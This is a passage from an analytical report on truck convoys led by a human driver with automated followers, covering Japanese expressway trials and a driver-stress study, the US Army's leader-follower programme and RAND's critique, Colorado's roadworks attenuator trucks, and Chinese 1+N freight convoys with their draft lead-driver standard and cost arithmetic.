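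The trucks on the road in 2019 had a version of this equipment. MLIT's *今年度の公道実証で使用する実証実験車両システム説明*, a description of the test vehicles, shows radar on every truck to detect vehicles alongside and behind, but cameras in place of mirrors only on the middle truck. The lead driver saw the camera images and radar detections on a display. Electronic roadside signs warned other drivers that the convoy was approaching a junction.

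Lane changes were the hardest thing for the lead driver to judge. The design document requires the system to check whether the convoy can change lanes safely and to show a visual warning whenever it cannot confirm this. If the driver turns on the indicator anyway, the system adds a sound or a vibration. The driver still decides whether to change lanes, but relies on sensors up to 54 metres away to judge whether it is safe.

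EDDI's lead drivers, who had one truck behind them with a colleague at the wheel, looked at their display about 15 per cent of the time. The Japanese lead driver had two trucks to look after and much more information to read. MLIT acknowledged in 2021 that driving such a long convoy while monitoring the trucks behind was a new task, and that nobody had yet defined the skills or training it needed. The ministry also called a system for monitoring the lead driver's condition "desirable" but did not require one, although no other driver would be there to notice if the lead driver fell asleep.

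### What the lead driver could command

A convoy could form only at a standstill, in a service area or a similar place. In MLIT's design document, drivers park the trucks in line, switch the followers to platoon mode, stop their engines and get out. The lead driver then uses remote control from the lead cab to start the followers' engines, put those trucks in gear and release their parking brakes. The system will not form a convoy if the trucks are badly aligned or in the wrong order.

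On the road, the lead driver controlled the followers mainly by driving the lead truck. They copied its speed and path, and their indicators and headlights followed its controls. MLIT allowed a follower to stray up to 50 centimetres sideways from the lead truck's path. A truck 2.5 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 50 centimetres to spare on each side, so a follower at the limit of this tolerance stays in its lane only if the lead driver keeps to the centre. If the lead truck drifts 20 centimetres to the left, a follower at the limit on that side will be 20 centimetres over the line.

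The driver did not choose the gap between trucks, which had to stay between 8 and 10 metres above 70 km/h, except in emergency braking. At lower speeds the minimum was 1 metre plus a tenth of a metre for each km/h, which gives 5 metres at 40 km/h. The upper limit was meant to keep other vehicles from cutting in, and the lower limit to leave room for an emergency stop. MLIT described these numbers as provisional because it had little data on either risk.

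Only the lead driver could dissolve the convoy, and only once every truck had its parking brake on. In EDDI, either driver could end the platoon at any time because the following truck had a driver who could take over. A lead driver in the Japanese convoy who became worried about the third truck could slow down, stop or leave the expressway, but could not hand control of that truck to anyone.

### When a car cut in or the link failed

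If a car entered a gap between the trucks, the system was to alert the lead driver and prompt them to slow down. MLIT left this to the driver because automatic braking might bring the lead truck too close to the car behind it. Signs on the trucks would ask the car's driver to leave the gap. If the car stayed, the followers would eventually stop by themselves, a response engineers call a minimal risk manoeuvre.

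The radio link had backup channels. If one channel failed, the convoy could continue on the others, with a yellow warning advising the lead driver to reduce speed. If all of them failed, a red warning would appear and the followers would stop automatically. Once they had begun to stop, they could not resume following.

MLIT preferred that the following trucks stop on the hard shoulder, but in the system the team built, they stopped in the traffic lane. In its 2021 review, MLIT listed how to recover them as an unsolved problem. Until the convoy was dissolved, the lead driver remained responsible for unoccupied trucks standing in a live lane, with no radio link through which to move them. MLIT traced this difficulty, and the convoy's trouble with debris and broken-down vehicles, to the decision to treat the whole convoy as one vehicle. It had defined the followers as vehicles that could not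 drive themselves. With that ability, they might have reached the shoulder.

Over the 41,000 kilometres of the trials, the team recorded 17 near misses, or about one every 2,400 kilometres. Most were cut-ins or attempted cut-ins. Nine happened where the road narrowed during work to widen it to three lanes. MLIT concluded that the convoy should keep to stretches with three lanes throughout.

The parallel system with a driver in every truck had 222 cut-ins in about 5,400 kilometres, or one every 24 kilometres. Its gaps were about 35 metres, so the hundredfold difference suggests that a 9- or 10-metre gap keeps most cars out. But its trucks also drove on other expressways with more junctions and shorter slip roads, and the team may have counted only the more alarming cut-ins as near misses. Neither figure shows how often the drivers in the following trucks had to steer or brake.

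### The heart rates of three lead drivers

The project also produced rare measurements of people leading automated trucks. Yuda, Hayano and Takahashi (2025), in *A Physiological Evaluation of Driver Workload in the Lead Vehicle*, analysed recordings from three male professional drivers with an average age of 38. The drivers wore chest sensors that measured heart rate, variation in the time between heartbeats, body movement and skin temperature. The sessions lasted 30 to 40 minutes and took place on three days, in a convoy of three trucks travelling at 80 km/h about 9 metres apart.

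In the condition labelled F1, the drivers' average heart rate was 103 beats per minute, compared with 89 when they drove alone. Their skin temperature was 31.0 °C, compared with 28.2 °C. The researchers take the warmer skin as a sign of a higher workload. The averages for each driver make this less convincing:

| Driver | Heart rate: F1 | Alone | Resting | Skin temperature: F1 | Alone | Resting |
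|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89 | 88 | 94 | 30.4 °C | 26.9 °C | 28.7 °C |
| B | 106 | 97 | 118 | 30.8 °C | 28.7 °C | 30.3 °C |
| C | 115 | 82 | 106 | 31.7 °C | 29.0 °C | 30.2 °C |

Driver C accounts for about three quarters of the difference in heart rate, and Driver A's heart rate hardly changed. All three men smoked during the rest period, which probably explains why their hearts beat faster at rest than when they drove alone. The rest readings therefore can't serve as a baseline.

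The results are also less certain than the statistics suggest, because the more than 400 readings analyzed came from only three people, and readings taken minutes apart from the same person tend to be alike. If each driver counts only once, a paired t-test on the published averages gives a p-value of about 0.27 for heart rate, which is far from significant, and about 0.02 for skin temperature. Skin temperature does seem to have been higher in F1, since the difference was at least 2 °C in all three men, but the cause is unclear.

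The article doesn't make clear what F1 was. One passage describes the participants driving the lead truck manually, while another describes the trucks driving themselves, with a person in the lead truck only as a precaution. MLIT's documents favour the first version, because they consistently describe a manually driven lead truck. The article also explains F1, F2 and F3 as the lead truck and the two following trucks, among which the drivers rotated. But *Evaluation of Physiological and Psychological Stress in Head Driver Leading Self-Driving Truck* (Yuda, Konishi and Takahashi, 2021), a conference abstract that seems to describe the same experiment, reports that each driver led the convoy three times and drove alone once. F1 to F3 would then be three successive sessions of leading.

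If the labels F1, F2 and F3 stand for truck positions, the drivers' hearts beat faster in the lead truck (an average of 103 beats per minute) than in the following trucks (96 and 98). If they stand for sessions, all three figures come from leading, and the comparison of 103 with 89 uses the highest of them. The averages for leading would then be 99 beats per minute and a skin temperature of 30.0 °C. Every driver's skin temperature fell from F1 to F2 to F3 to the solo drive, which might mean only that the men cooled down during the day.

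The solo drive was the return trip, made after the drivers had finished leading or riding in the convoy, so they may simply have been relieved that the demanding part was over. The researchers tried to balance the order of the convoy runs, but the return trip could not come first. They also acknowledge that they did not account for the surrounding temperature or earlier fatigue.

Yuda, Hayano and Takahashi write that they found no significant differences in heart-rate variability, but their tables show that all four of their measures of it differed significantly across the conditions. None differed significantly between F1 and driving alone, whereas all four did between F2 and driving alone. One component that tends to rise when people relax was higher in F2 than in the solo drive, but so was a ratio that researchers often read as a sign of stress. The article's abstract reports the skin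 temperature result and omits heart rate, which also differed significantly in the published analysis.

Skin temperature is also hard to interpret as a measure of stress. The researchers explain that sudden stress usually cools the skin and suggest that long concentration may warm it, so either a fall or a rise could count as evidence of stress. The drivers' skin was warmer while they rested and smoked than while they drove alone, so skin temperature did not simply rise with the work of driving.

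The measurements are consistent with leading a convoy being more stressful than driving alone, and EDDI's drivers had said leading was slightly more demanding. But the researchers did not ask the Japanese drivers how hard they found the task or record how they used the steering wheel and pedals. The following trucks also had drivers aboard, so the experiment could not measure the strain of being responsible for trucks with no one aboard.

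### From convoys to single trucks

In June 2019 the government still hoped for a commercial service with unmanned following trucks as early as 2022, according to MLIT's *高速道路におけるトラック隊列走行の公道実証を実施します* (2019). In the press release on the February 2021 run, when the following trucks had empty driver's seats, the goal was Level 4 trucks on expressways from fiscal 2025, and MLIT described the convoy as a step towards them. Its list of unsolved problems helps to explain the change. Three trucks had to line up in a crowded service area before leaving, somebody had to match trucks going the same way, and no company had yet agreed to run such a service.

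A five-year plan from the research institute AIST proposed using some of the technology in Level 4 test trucks that could join and leave a convoy more flexibly. Japan also kept working on platoons with a driver in every truck and proposed an international standard for platooning systems, which METI reports has since been issued. But in November 2024, UD Trucks (2024), one of the manufacturers involved, described the aim of the successor project as driverless trucks that drive independently, for use on expressways from fiscal 2026.

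From March 2025, the government gave automated trucks a priority lane on about 100 kilometres of the Shin-Tomei expressway between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. (The Japan Times, 2025). Progress has been slower than targeted. The trade publication EVMagz describes a trial in February and March 2026, again led by Toyota Tsusho, in which a single semi-trailer truck drove at Level 2 on the Shin-Tomei and Tomei expressways. The truck still needed constant human supervision, five years after the run with empty driver's seats.

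The idea of a human-led convoy has meanwhile returned in farming. Nineteen municipalities in Tokachi, a farming region of Hokkaido, wanted to move robot tractors along public roads in convoy with a manned truck. They asked the government to treat a tractor as having a driver aboard if someone in the truck was watching it. The National Police Agency's reply, *ロボットトラクタの公道走行の促進に向けた警察の取組* (2026), proposed alternatives. The municipalities could start at once without a permit if each tractor carried a test driver. For tractors with nobody aboard, the agency proposed a simplified Level 4 permit, limited to low speeds and quiet roads. These tractors would drive unmanned on straight stretches, but at first a person would have to be aboard at every junction.

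## US Army convoys with unmanned followers

The US Army wanted soldiers out of its following trucks because its convoys came under attack, whereas Japan wanted drivers out because it was running short of them. In Iraq and Afghanistan, insurgents planted bombs along supply convoy routes. Tadjdeh (2022), in *Army Sees Progress with Leader-Follower Vehicle Technology*, recounts that the military spent billions of dollars on vehicles that could withstand a blast, while pursuing a slower effort to send out convoys with fewer people in them. In the U.S. Army's *Army autonomous vehicles dedicated to 88M fallen Soldiers*, an assistant manager of the programme hopes that it will mean fewer "Gold Star families", the American term for families of people who die in military service.

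The second aim was to move more supplies. A long convoy run can last 17 hours, and trucks that need no rest could set out again as soon as a fresh lead crew was ready. Johnson, Rothblatt and Overton (2021) write in *The Future is now at JRTC* that the Army did not intend to shrink its truck companies. Soldiers no longer needed in the following trucks would crew escort vehicles, rest or do other work. Johnson commanded the company that tested the trucks, and Overton was responsible for working out what the Army needed from them.

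### One crew and four empty trucks

The Army called its system Expedient Leader Follower. It used the Palletized Load System, a heavy Oshkosh truck that loads and unloads its own cargo. Each truck normally carries two soldiers, so five trucks need ten. With the leader-follower system, two soldiers in the first truck could lead four unmanned trucks. The Army hoped that by the 2030s one crew would lead nine.

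Accounts differ on the number of followers. Army Times reports that a manned vehicle typically led nine, and a manager at Robotic Research, which supplied the automation, told Tadjdeh that a convoy usually had seven or eight vehicles. Johnson, who was in the best position to know, reports that her company trained with four followers.

The followers copy the lead truck's path from a trail of electronic "breadcrumbs", much as SARTRE's cars did. The method is even more useful to an army, because tracks across open country lack the painted lines that ordinary lane-keeping systems need.

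According to Army Times, the follower trucks would not stop at a stop sign or make a left turn on their own, because they did only what the lead vehicle had done. If the lead driver crossed a junction through a gap in traffic, four trucks could therefore follow after the gap had closed. This matters much less on a military range or on a road that soldiers have cleared.

Johnson and colleagues claim that the trucks could already drive on any surface and in any conditions as if each had a full crew. That is hard to reconcile with the supplier's comments to Tadjdeh a few months later that he wanted tougher sensors and better integration between the vehicles and their equipment. The Army's project officer also said that reliability, among other things, still needed to improve.

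### What the lead crew has to do

The two soldiers in the lead truck are a driver and a truck commander. One of them controls the followers through a screen, which Asymmetric Dialogue's *Army Rolling Ahead With Manned-Unmanned Convoys* (2018) attributes to DCS Corp. Johnson and colleagues do not specify which soldier, but it is presumably the commander, since the driver has to watch the road. This is an advantage over the German and Japanese convoys, whose lead drivers had to look away from the road to check on the trucks behind. The Army's arrangement requires an extra person, but the lead truck needed two soldiers anyway.

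The screen also let the crew give orders that a lead driver on a motorway never needs. By early 2022, soldiers could command the unmanned trucks to form a column or to park nose to tail or side by side. They could also reverse a convoy with trailers without leaving the protection of their armoured cab to insert a locking pin.

The hardest work begins when a follower can't go on. Army Times describes a human driver taking over to steer trucks around an obstacle, a disabled vehicle or an ambush and back onto the route. In *Leader–Follower vehicles to offer Army increased operational capability* (Wakefield, 2021), an Army engineer explains that each truck can be driven from its own cab or remotely. A soldier driving remotely stays under cover but sees the ground only through cameras and can give little attention to the other trucks. A soldier who walks back to drive the stuck truck from its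 cab has a better view but loses the protection that leaving the truck empty was supposed to provide.

If the second truck in a column of five stops, the three behind it will presumably stop too, cutting the crew in the lead truck off from most of its convoy. Robotic Research was working on "safe harbor" functions, which determine what a truck does after an attack or a sensor failure. Such a function can move the truck to a safer place or put it in a safer state, but somebody still has to decide whether to go back for it.

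The lead crew may not have the authority to abandon a disabled truck. *Never Leave a Fallen Robot*, a Modern War Institute article on unmanned military systems in general, points out that a unit returning for a disabled vehicle goes to a place the enemy is probably watching and can probably hit. If the unit leaves the vehicle, the enemy may capture useful equipment. The article concludes that the choice requires direct command involvement. The lead crew can halt the convoy or drive on, but a more senior officer may have to decide by radio, with little time, whether to leave the truck behind.

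### When the lead vehicle is also the escort

In the planned convoy of nine followers, an armoured escort such as the Joint Light Tactical Vehicle would replace the cargo truck as lead vehicle, according to Johnson and colleagues. Its driver, truck commander and gunner would guard the convoy as well as lead it, and the commander would have more than twice as many trucks to look after.

These two duties can conflict. An escort protects a convoy partly by being free to leave the column, for instance to block a side road or drive towards an attacker. But the followers copy the lead vehicle's path, so its crew would have to stop or release nine trucks before doing either. The gunner could keep watching for attackers, but the driver and commander would have to deal with the convoy just when they were most needed for the fight.

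Another truck could take over. The supplier told Tadjdeh that every truck had the same kit and that any of them could lead. But someone would first have to climb into an empty truck or drive it remotely, and if a bomb has disabled the lead vehicle, the only people who could do so may be hurt. The system exposes fewer people to attack but also leaves fewer to cope with one, whereas a conventional convoy of ten trucks would still have 18 soldiers to drive on or help.

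### RAND's case for one soldier in every truck

In *Autonomous Vehicle Technology May Improve Safety for U.S. Army Convoys* (2020), RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US military, compared three ways to automate a convoy. The last column of the table restates RAND's percentages as the number of soldiers still at risk for every 100 at risk in an ordinary convoy.

| RAND's name for it | Who is aboard | Reduction in soldiers at risk | Still at risk, out of 100 |
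|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally manned | A crew in the lead truck and one soldier in each follower | 28% | 72 |
| Partially unmanned | A crew in the lead truck and nobody in the followers | 37% | 63 |
| Fully autonomous | Nobody in any of the trucks | 78% | 22 |

RAND's figure for empty followers, 37 people removed in every 100, is surprisingly low. If taking one of the two soldiers out of each follower removes 28, taking out both should remove 56. RAND probably counted fewer automated trucks in this arrangement, perhaps because a crew can lead only a few empty trucks and a long convoy would need several crews. The 22 soldiers who remain in the fully autonomous case presumably ride in escort vehicles.

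RAND recommended the minimally manned convoy as a bridge until unmanned followers were ready. Shawn McKay, the lead author, argued that the technology had mostly been tested on well-kept roads with standard markings, but an Army convoy might meet bad roads, open ground, herds of animals and enemy fire. If an unmanned truck stops at an obstacle it can't handle, the whole convoy becomes vulnerable. A soldier in the cab can drive the truck on.

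The numbers support him better than they first appear to. Emptying the followers takes only nine more soldiers in every 100 off the road than leaving one soldier in each follower. Suppose that the danger is proportional to the number of soldiers on the road multiplied by the time they spend there. The convoy with empty followers then loses its advantage if stuck trucks lengthen the journey by 14 per cent, or about 50 minutes on a six-hour trip. A shorter delay might also cancel the advantage, because a stationary convoy is probably easier to attack than a moving one.

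But this interim arrangement depends on soldiers who mostly watch. In its own summary, reprinted in *Automatización de columnas de vehículos militares*, a page from Argentina's defence university (UNDEF), RAND names human-factors design as the arrangement's main technical drawback. RAND calls for better ways to convey what the sensors perceive, warnings that reach more than one sense, and better communication with people outside the truck. It also expects the remaining soldiers to carry a heavier mental load, because they take over tasks that a second person used to do.

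How much this weakness matters depends on what the soldier is there for. One purpose is to catch the automation's mistakes, and the simulator experiments give little reason to rely on soldiers for this. Half of de Waard's participants did not respond to a malfunction. The Swedish truck drivers grew sleepier within 45 minutes, and an Army convoy may be on the road for many hours. The arrangement also removes the soldier in the next seat, who could talk to the driver or notice that the driver had fallen asleep. Fear of attack might keep people alert, though looking for hidden bombs is itself a vigilance task.

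The soldier's other purpose is to drive the truck after it has stopped. This requires very little vigilance, because the soldier can feel the truck stop, and even someone who has been half asleep can get it moving sooner than a crew several hundred metres ahead. McKay's warning about a halted convoy concerns this purpose. RAND's recommendation is therefore convincing for trucks that stop when the system is uncertain, but much less convincing for trucks that may drive into a ditch without detecting a problem.

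Putting a soldier in every following truck would expose all of them to danger for the sake of the few trucks that get stuck. Whether this is worthwhile depends mainly on how often followers get stuck on the kinds of ground the Army uses. A long trial with real truck crews could measure how often this happens.

According to RAND, lead crews might also have more to manage, while the convoy commander might have fewer people to direct. The Army would need more senior drivers and fewer beginners. If fewer soldiers started out driving ordinary trucks, Bainbridge's problem of fading skills would extend to whole careers, and the summary does not explain where the senior drivers would come from.

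### A year with the 41st Transportation Company

The Army went ahead with unmanned followers, and in September 2020 it began a year-long demonstration at Fort Polk, Louisiana, with the 41st Transportation Company, one of two active-duty companies that used these trucks. The company had 60 of the trucks, in two platoons of 30, and the Army equipped all of them for the demonstration.

Asymmetric Dialogue describes the plan from two years earlier, a 12-month trial due to start in late fiscal 2019, in which about 30 automated trucks would work alongside 30 manned ones. That would have allowed a direct comparison of delays, breakdowns and strain on crews between the two groups. Once all 60 trucks had the equipment, the company could still drive some by hand, but it no longer had a separate group for comparison.

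The demonstration served mainly to improve the system and to work out how a truck company should use it. Each month the soldiers went on a training mission of three to five days and then gave the engineers feedback. The engineers aimed to update the software every 90 days. Soldiers asked for grid lines on the remote-driving cameras to better judge what was around the truck, and got them 90 days later. The request suggests that they had trouble judging distances on a screen. A separate team collected data to decide which manuals and training courses the Army would have to change.

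Army Times reports that the trucks drove at least 2,000 "unmanned" miles (about 3,200 kilometres) over a few years. If that figure adds together every truck's distance, the average is about 54 kilometres per truck, whereas EDDI's two trucks covered some 35,000 kilometres. Soldiers rode along, but the newspaper does not make clear where they sat. If some were in the followers, the tests resembled RAND's minimally manned convoy more than an unmanned one. The Army covered another 3,000 miles (4,800 kilometres) with several types of truck in a 2021 exercise in the Arizona desert.

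None of these accounts includes the figures that would settle the argument with RAND, such as how often a follower stopped, how long the crew took to get it moving or how hard they found the work. The accounts come from officers, officials and suppliers with a stake in the programme, and they describe what the trucks could do and what the engineers had fixed. The soldiers' monthly comments evidently influenced the design, but the improvements do not show how heavy the crew's workload was.

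### Why the Army stopped building its own

Johnson and colleagues expected the Army to have six companies fully equipped with leader-follower trucks by fiscal 2023. Instead, the Army announced in May 2023 that it was closing the programme. Breaking Defense's *Army closing down ‘leader-follower’ robotic truck development, eyeing commercial solutions* reports that the Army was paying Oshkosh and Robotic Research to wind down the work and turn the trucks back into ordinary ones. Robotic Research said it had received $53.1 million for the final 60 months.

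The Army made the decision because it wanted to buy automation that companies had already developed and fit it to its own trucks. It did not cite accidents or overworked crews. An official of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, spoke of a private-sector "revolution" in unmanned ground vehicles over the previous two decades. The closure reflected a choice about who should write the software, and it did not settle whether two soldiers can manage four empty trucks in a war.

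Leader-follower trucks had used the Army's Robotic Technology Kernel, a government-owned library of driving programs. In December 2025 the Army's chief technology officer, Alex Miller, confirmed that the Army had also discontinued this software, according to Breaking Defense's *Possible cuts loom as Army streamlines ground vehicle autonomy efforts*. He added that the leader-follower effort was continuing under a new office.

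### Trucks that may not need a leader

The replacement is called the Autonomous Transport Vehicle System. *Prototyping agreements awarded for Autonomous Tactical Vehicle System* (Higgins, 2023) reports awards worth $14.8 million to three companies, including Robotic Research, later renamed Forterra. Each company had to deliver four prototypes. Two companies were left by early 2025, when Major General Michelle Donahue said she expected the trucks to increase by 50 per cent the amount a division's truck companies could keep moving. She spoke before the soldiers' trials planned for that year, and warned that a stalled defence budget could delay the final choice (*Army picks Carnegie, Forterra for autonomous logistics truck prototyping*, Breaking Defense, 2025).

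In 2026 the Army chose Carnegie Robotics to provide the autonomy for its heavy logistics trucks. Defense Daily's *Army Picks Carnegie Robotics To Be Autonomy Provider For Heavy Logistics Trucks* reports that the Army aims to give prototypes to a unit by the middle of fiscal 2027 (about spring 2027). In June the Army asked the company to submit a proposal for a ten-year production contract. The notice, which SamSearch's *AUTONOMOUS TRANSPORT VEHICLE SYSTEM (ATV-S)* (2026) reproduces, lists three ways of using the trucks: moving in a convoy, being driven remotely by a soldier, and following a preplanned route.

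A lead crew picks its path as it drives and can avoid a fresh hole or a suspicious heap of rubble, and the followers then avoid it too. With a planned route, a person has the same authority over the path but uses it beforehand, on a map, and the truck must deal with whatever has changed since. But nobody has to drive the first vehicle, which is where the leader-follower system concentrates the danger. Commanders will be able to choose between the two, and will presumably want a human leader where the ground is least predictable, which may also be where an attack is most likely.

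Other recent Army projects involve smaller vehicles or safer roads. In July 2026 the Army picked five companies to develop medium-sized supply robots for dangerous delivery routes (Breaking Defense, 2026). A month later it selected six for robots that would resupply infantry near the front and could also evacuate the wounded (John, 2026, *U.S. Army announces vendors for Infantry Last Tactical Mile Operations*). In November it began testing commercial self-driving cars and vans at Fort Benning in Georgia. People would drive them for the first few weeks to map the routes, and after that the vehicles are supposed to find their own way without a lead truck to follow (Nieberg, 2026, *The Army is testing self-driving vehicles at bases in Georgia and Texas*).

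### An empty truck behind a roadworks crew

Civilian road crews have a similar reason to remove the driver from a following vehicle. They often work ahead of a truck with a large crash cushion on its back, called a truck-mounted attenuator, which protects them from drivers who fail to notice the roadworks. Somebody normally has to sit in this truck, which is meant to take the impact. In 2017 Colorado's transport department introduced a version that could follow a human-driven truck with nobody in the cab, using leader-follower technology with military origins.

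The task is easier than the Army's. The trucks move slowly along a short stretch of road that the crew knows in advance, and a colleague can usually reach a stalled truck without coming under fire. But the crew in the lead vehicle again has another job, because on a line-painting run it is there to paint and must also watch the empty truck. The distance between the two vehicles also matters for a different reason than in a freight platoon. A crash can push the follower into the workers if it is too close, and a car can pull in ahead of it, past the crash cushion, if it is too far back.

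## Commercial convoys in China with one driver and several driverless trucks

Two Chinese companies, KargoBot and Pony.ai, are trying to build freight businesses on convoys with one person in the first truck and nobody at the wheel of the others. The industry calls this arrangement "1+N", where N is the number of followers. Japan tested it and then moved away from it. KargoBot, a spin-off from the ride-hailing company Didi, hauls coal and other bulk goods in northern China. Pony.ai, better known for its robotaxis, also carries freight by truck between Beijing and Tianjin.

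Unlike the Japanese followers, the Chinese ones are Level 4 trucks that can drive themselves and should be able to find a safe place to pull over if they lose the radio link. The lead driver therefore has less to do when things go well, and the companies can plan for more followers.

### Coal from Ordos and consumer goods to Tianjin

KargoBot's main service is around Ordos, a coal-mining city in Inner Mongolia. According to The Driven's *Electric trucks in China have already ditched diesel* (2026), each human-led convoy has two to six followers. Garage 42's *Can L4 Freight Achieve Sustainability Without Burning Money?* (2026), which relays the company's own account, puts the gap between trucks at 10 metres. It also reports a fleet of more than 400 vehicles and 45 million kilometres of operation by July 2026.

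It is hard to tell how much of that distance was driverless freight. China Daily's *Experts eye future of autonomous trunking logistics* (2025) gives earlier totals of 20 million kilometres and 200 million tonne-kilometres, an average of 10 tonnes of cargo per kilometre. A loaded coal truck carries about 30 tonnes, so either the trucks covered much of the distance empty or the total includes driving that carried no freight. The published totals also do not separate trips with nobody in the followers from trips with an attendant aboard.

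Some of KargoBot's milestones were tests. China Daily's *Inner Mongolia's first cross-regional road test completes* (2025) describes one in which a driver led a single automated truck 98 kilometres from Ordos to Baotou. The article also puts the company's annual revenue at 300 million yuan (about $41 million), so customers are paying it to move goods.

Pony.ai started with single trucks. In January 2024 it received a permit to carry freight on the expressway between Beijing and Tianjin at up to 90 km/h with a safety operator in the driver's seat, according to *Pony.ai secures historic permit for self-driving trucks* (Du, 2024). The service began that April with the logistics company Sinotrans, at first carrying mostly everyday consumer goods. By January 2025 the trucks had carried nearly 500 standard containers' worth of cargo over 45,000 kilometres, according to Xinhua's *Chinese firm launches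 expressway unmanned truck platoon self-driving testing* (2025). Pony.ai did not receive permission to test following trucks with empty driver's seats until that month, so these figures do not cover convoys with driverless followers.

By the end of 2024 the company had logged 5 million kilometres of road tests and 860 million tonne-kilometres of freight. Most of that freight must have travelled on other trips, presumably with people driving, because moving it all during the tests would have required an average load of 172 tonnes per truck.

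In *Scaling Autonomous Freight* (August 2026), an account of its truck business, Pony.ai expects to deploy 500 to 1,000 of its new heavy trucks over the next two to three years. The trucks can drive alone or in a convoy. Truck services brought in $10.2 million in the first quarter of 2026, but the company does not say how much came from convoys. Its competitor Trunk is more cautious. The industry overview in Trunk's draft share prospectus, *行業概覽* (2026), describes automated long-haul freight in China as still in the testing and pilot stage.

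### Whether the person in front drives or supervises

KargoBot's lead truck is partly automated, at Level 2. The Driven describes the truck as human-driven and reports that its driver handles the hardest manoeuvres, such as a chaotic toll plaza or messy roadworks. The driver therefore probably supervises on open highway and drives by hand where the road gets difficult. KargoBot does not appear to have published how much time the driver spends on each.

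It is less clear whether a person drives Pony.ai's lead truck. In November 2025 the company described the truck as human-driven, but five months later it called the person in it a "safety operator", which usually means someone who supervises automation. Trans.info's *One driver, five trucks* describes the job as a shift from driving one truck by hand to overseeing a convoy.

Unlike EDDI's lead drivers, a person supervising a Level 2 truck does not have to steer, and so must monitor the automation in the lead truck as well as the trucks behind.

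### A draft job description for lead drivers

The fullest account of the work is *Intelligent and connected vehicle* (2025), a draft standard that the China Society of Automotive Engineers (CSAE) released for comment in November 2025. KargoBot is listed first among the drafting organisations, which also include Pony.ai and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

Before departure, the lead driver inspects every follower's tyres, bodywork and sensors. The driver enters each truck's trailer type and load, then tests functions such as emergency braking and pulling over. On the road, the driver watches the traffic as well as the speed, position and spacing of the trucks. Before changing lanes, the driver must check for vehicles alongside or approaching that would get in a follower's way. After overtaking, the driver must wait until every truck has passed before moving back.

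If a car cuts in, the driver should let it in and slow down gently until the followers have closed up again. At a toll station, the driver checks that the payment method matches the system's settings and then drives slowly until the last truck is through. In bad weather, the driver should slow down and increase the gaps. If conditions exceed what the system can handle, the driver should lead the convoy to a safe place to stop.

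Under the draft, lead drivers are also not to intervene unless they have to, presumably because the followers copy the lead truck's path and would repeat any needless correction. But when a follower requests help, leaves its permitted conditions, breaks a traffic rule or risks a collision, the driver must be able to take it over safely within ten seconds.

Ten seconds is generous for a person, but a truck at 80 km/h covers 222 metres in that time, more than twenty times KargoBot's 10-metre gap. The follower's own automation therefore has to handle anything urgent, and the lead driver can help only with less urgent problems. The draft does not describe the controls someone in the first cab would use to take over the fifth truck. Unlike the US Army's two-person lead crews, a lone driver would first have to stop the lead truck or leave it to its Level 2 automation.

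Lead drivers would need at least three years' safe driving experience and 50 hours each of theory and practical training, twice what EDDI's drivers received. They would have to score at least 90 out of 100 in both written and practical examinations, take a check at least once a month, and retrain after more than seven days away from the job. These rules address the loss of skill, but the draft sets no maximum number of following trucks and no limit on how long a person may lead a convoy without a break.

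### Beijing's three stages

Beijing's rules for truck platoons, which date from May 2024, let companies remove people from the following trucks in stages. Gasgoo's *Pony.ai granted to conduct autonomous truck platoon testing in Beijing* explains that companies had to begin with a safety operator in every truck. The city would then allow an empty driver's seat, with a safety attendant still aboard, and eventually an empty cab.

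| Stage for following trucks | KargoBot | Pony.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Safety operator in the driver's seat | 2024 | May 2024 |
| Empty driver's seat, attendant aboard | January 2025 | January 2025 |
| Nobody in the cab | No permit announced | Announced April 2026 |

Gabriella reports in *KargoBot greenlighted for truck platooning test with driverless follow vehicles in Beijing* that KargoBot's second permit covered parts of the Beijing–Taipei and Daxing Airport expressways. Both are in a zone where the city opened about 143 kilometres of fast roads to automated vehicles. KargoBot does not appear to have announced a later Beijing permit. Its service in Inner Mongolia operates under separate local permissions, which the table does not cover.

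Pony.ai's latest permits cover two expressways between Beijing and Tianjin. Its press release, *Pony.ai Drives Commercialization at Scale with Lower-Cost Robotaxis* (2026), describes followers that run "without a human driver in the cab". This most naturally means an empty cab, though the wording could also allow an attendant who is not a driver. The release calls these "operations" permits but does not report how many convoys have run under them.

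The companies' claims to be first don't reliably show who is ahead. In November 2024, KargoBot gained permission to test trucks across Beijing, Tianjin, Hebei and Inner Mongolia. Two months later, *Pony.ai approved for autonomous truck platooning test with empty driver's seat* (Gabriella, 2025) called Pony.ai the only company licensed to test across Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei.

### What each extra follower saves

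A six-truck convoy with one driver needs five fewer drivers than six ordinary trucks, a reduction of five sixths, which matches the 83 per cent labour saving that KargoBot claims. In general, a convoy with N followers saves N/(N + 1) of the drivers. These calculations leave out dispatchers, maintenance staff and anyone who watches the trucks from a control room. They also assume that nobody rides in the followers. At Beijing's first two stages, a six-truck convoy still has six people in it and saves no labour.

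Pony.ai projects that a convoy of one driven truck and four driverless ones would cut freight costs per kilometre by 29 per cent. The convoy would need 80 per cent fewer drivers than five ordinary trucks. If the whole saving came from wages, wages would have to be about 36 per cent of the cost of running an ordinary truck. Lower energy use could account for part of the saving, but the savings must also cover the cost of the automation equipment.

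In *Pony.ai Announces Gen-4 Autonomous Truck Lineup* (2025), the company also projects a 195 per cent rise in profit margin. These two projections are consistent if an ordinary haulier keeps about 13 per cent of its revenue as profit and the convoy operator charges the same price. The margin would then rise to about 38 per cent. But if several companies ran such convoys, they would probably compete on price and pass much of the saving on to customers. Garage 42 reports an even larger advantage for KargoBot, with margins three to six times those of traditional freight, but provides no accounts to verify this.

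Each additional follower adds less to the labour saving. The first halves the number of drivers, while a fifth raises the saving only from 80 to 83 per cent. The US Army's goal of nine followers would raise it to 90 per cent. But the lead driver's work probably grows at least in proportion to the number of trucks.

### How often the driver would already be busy

A simple formula shows how quickly that work could add up:

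share of time spent helping = number of followers × requests per follower per hour × hours per request

In a hypothetical example, each follower needs help twice an hour, for three minutes each time, so each one occupies the lead driver for six minutes an hour, or 10 per cent of the time.

| Followers | Drivers saved | Lead driver's time spent helping (invented example) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
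| 4 | 80% | 40% |
| 5 | 83% | 50% |
| 6 | 86% | 60% |
| 9 | 90% | 90% |

Going from four followers to nine saves another tenth of the drivers but more than doubles the time the remaining driver spends helping. That driver also has to drive or supervise the lead truck.

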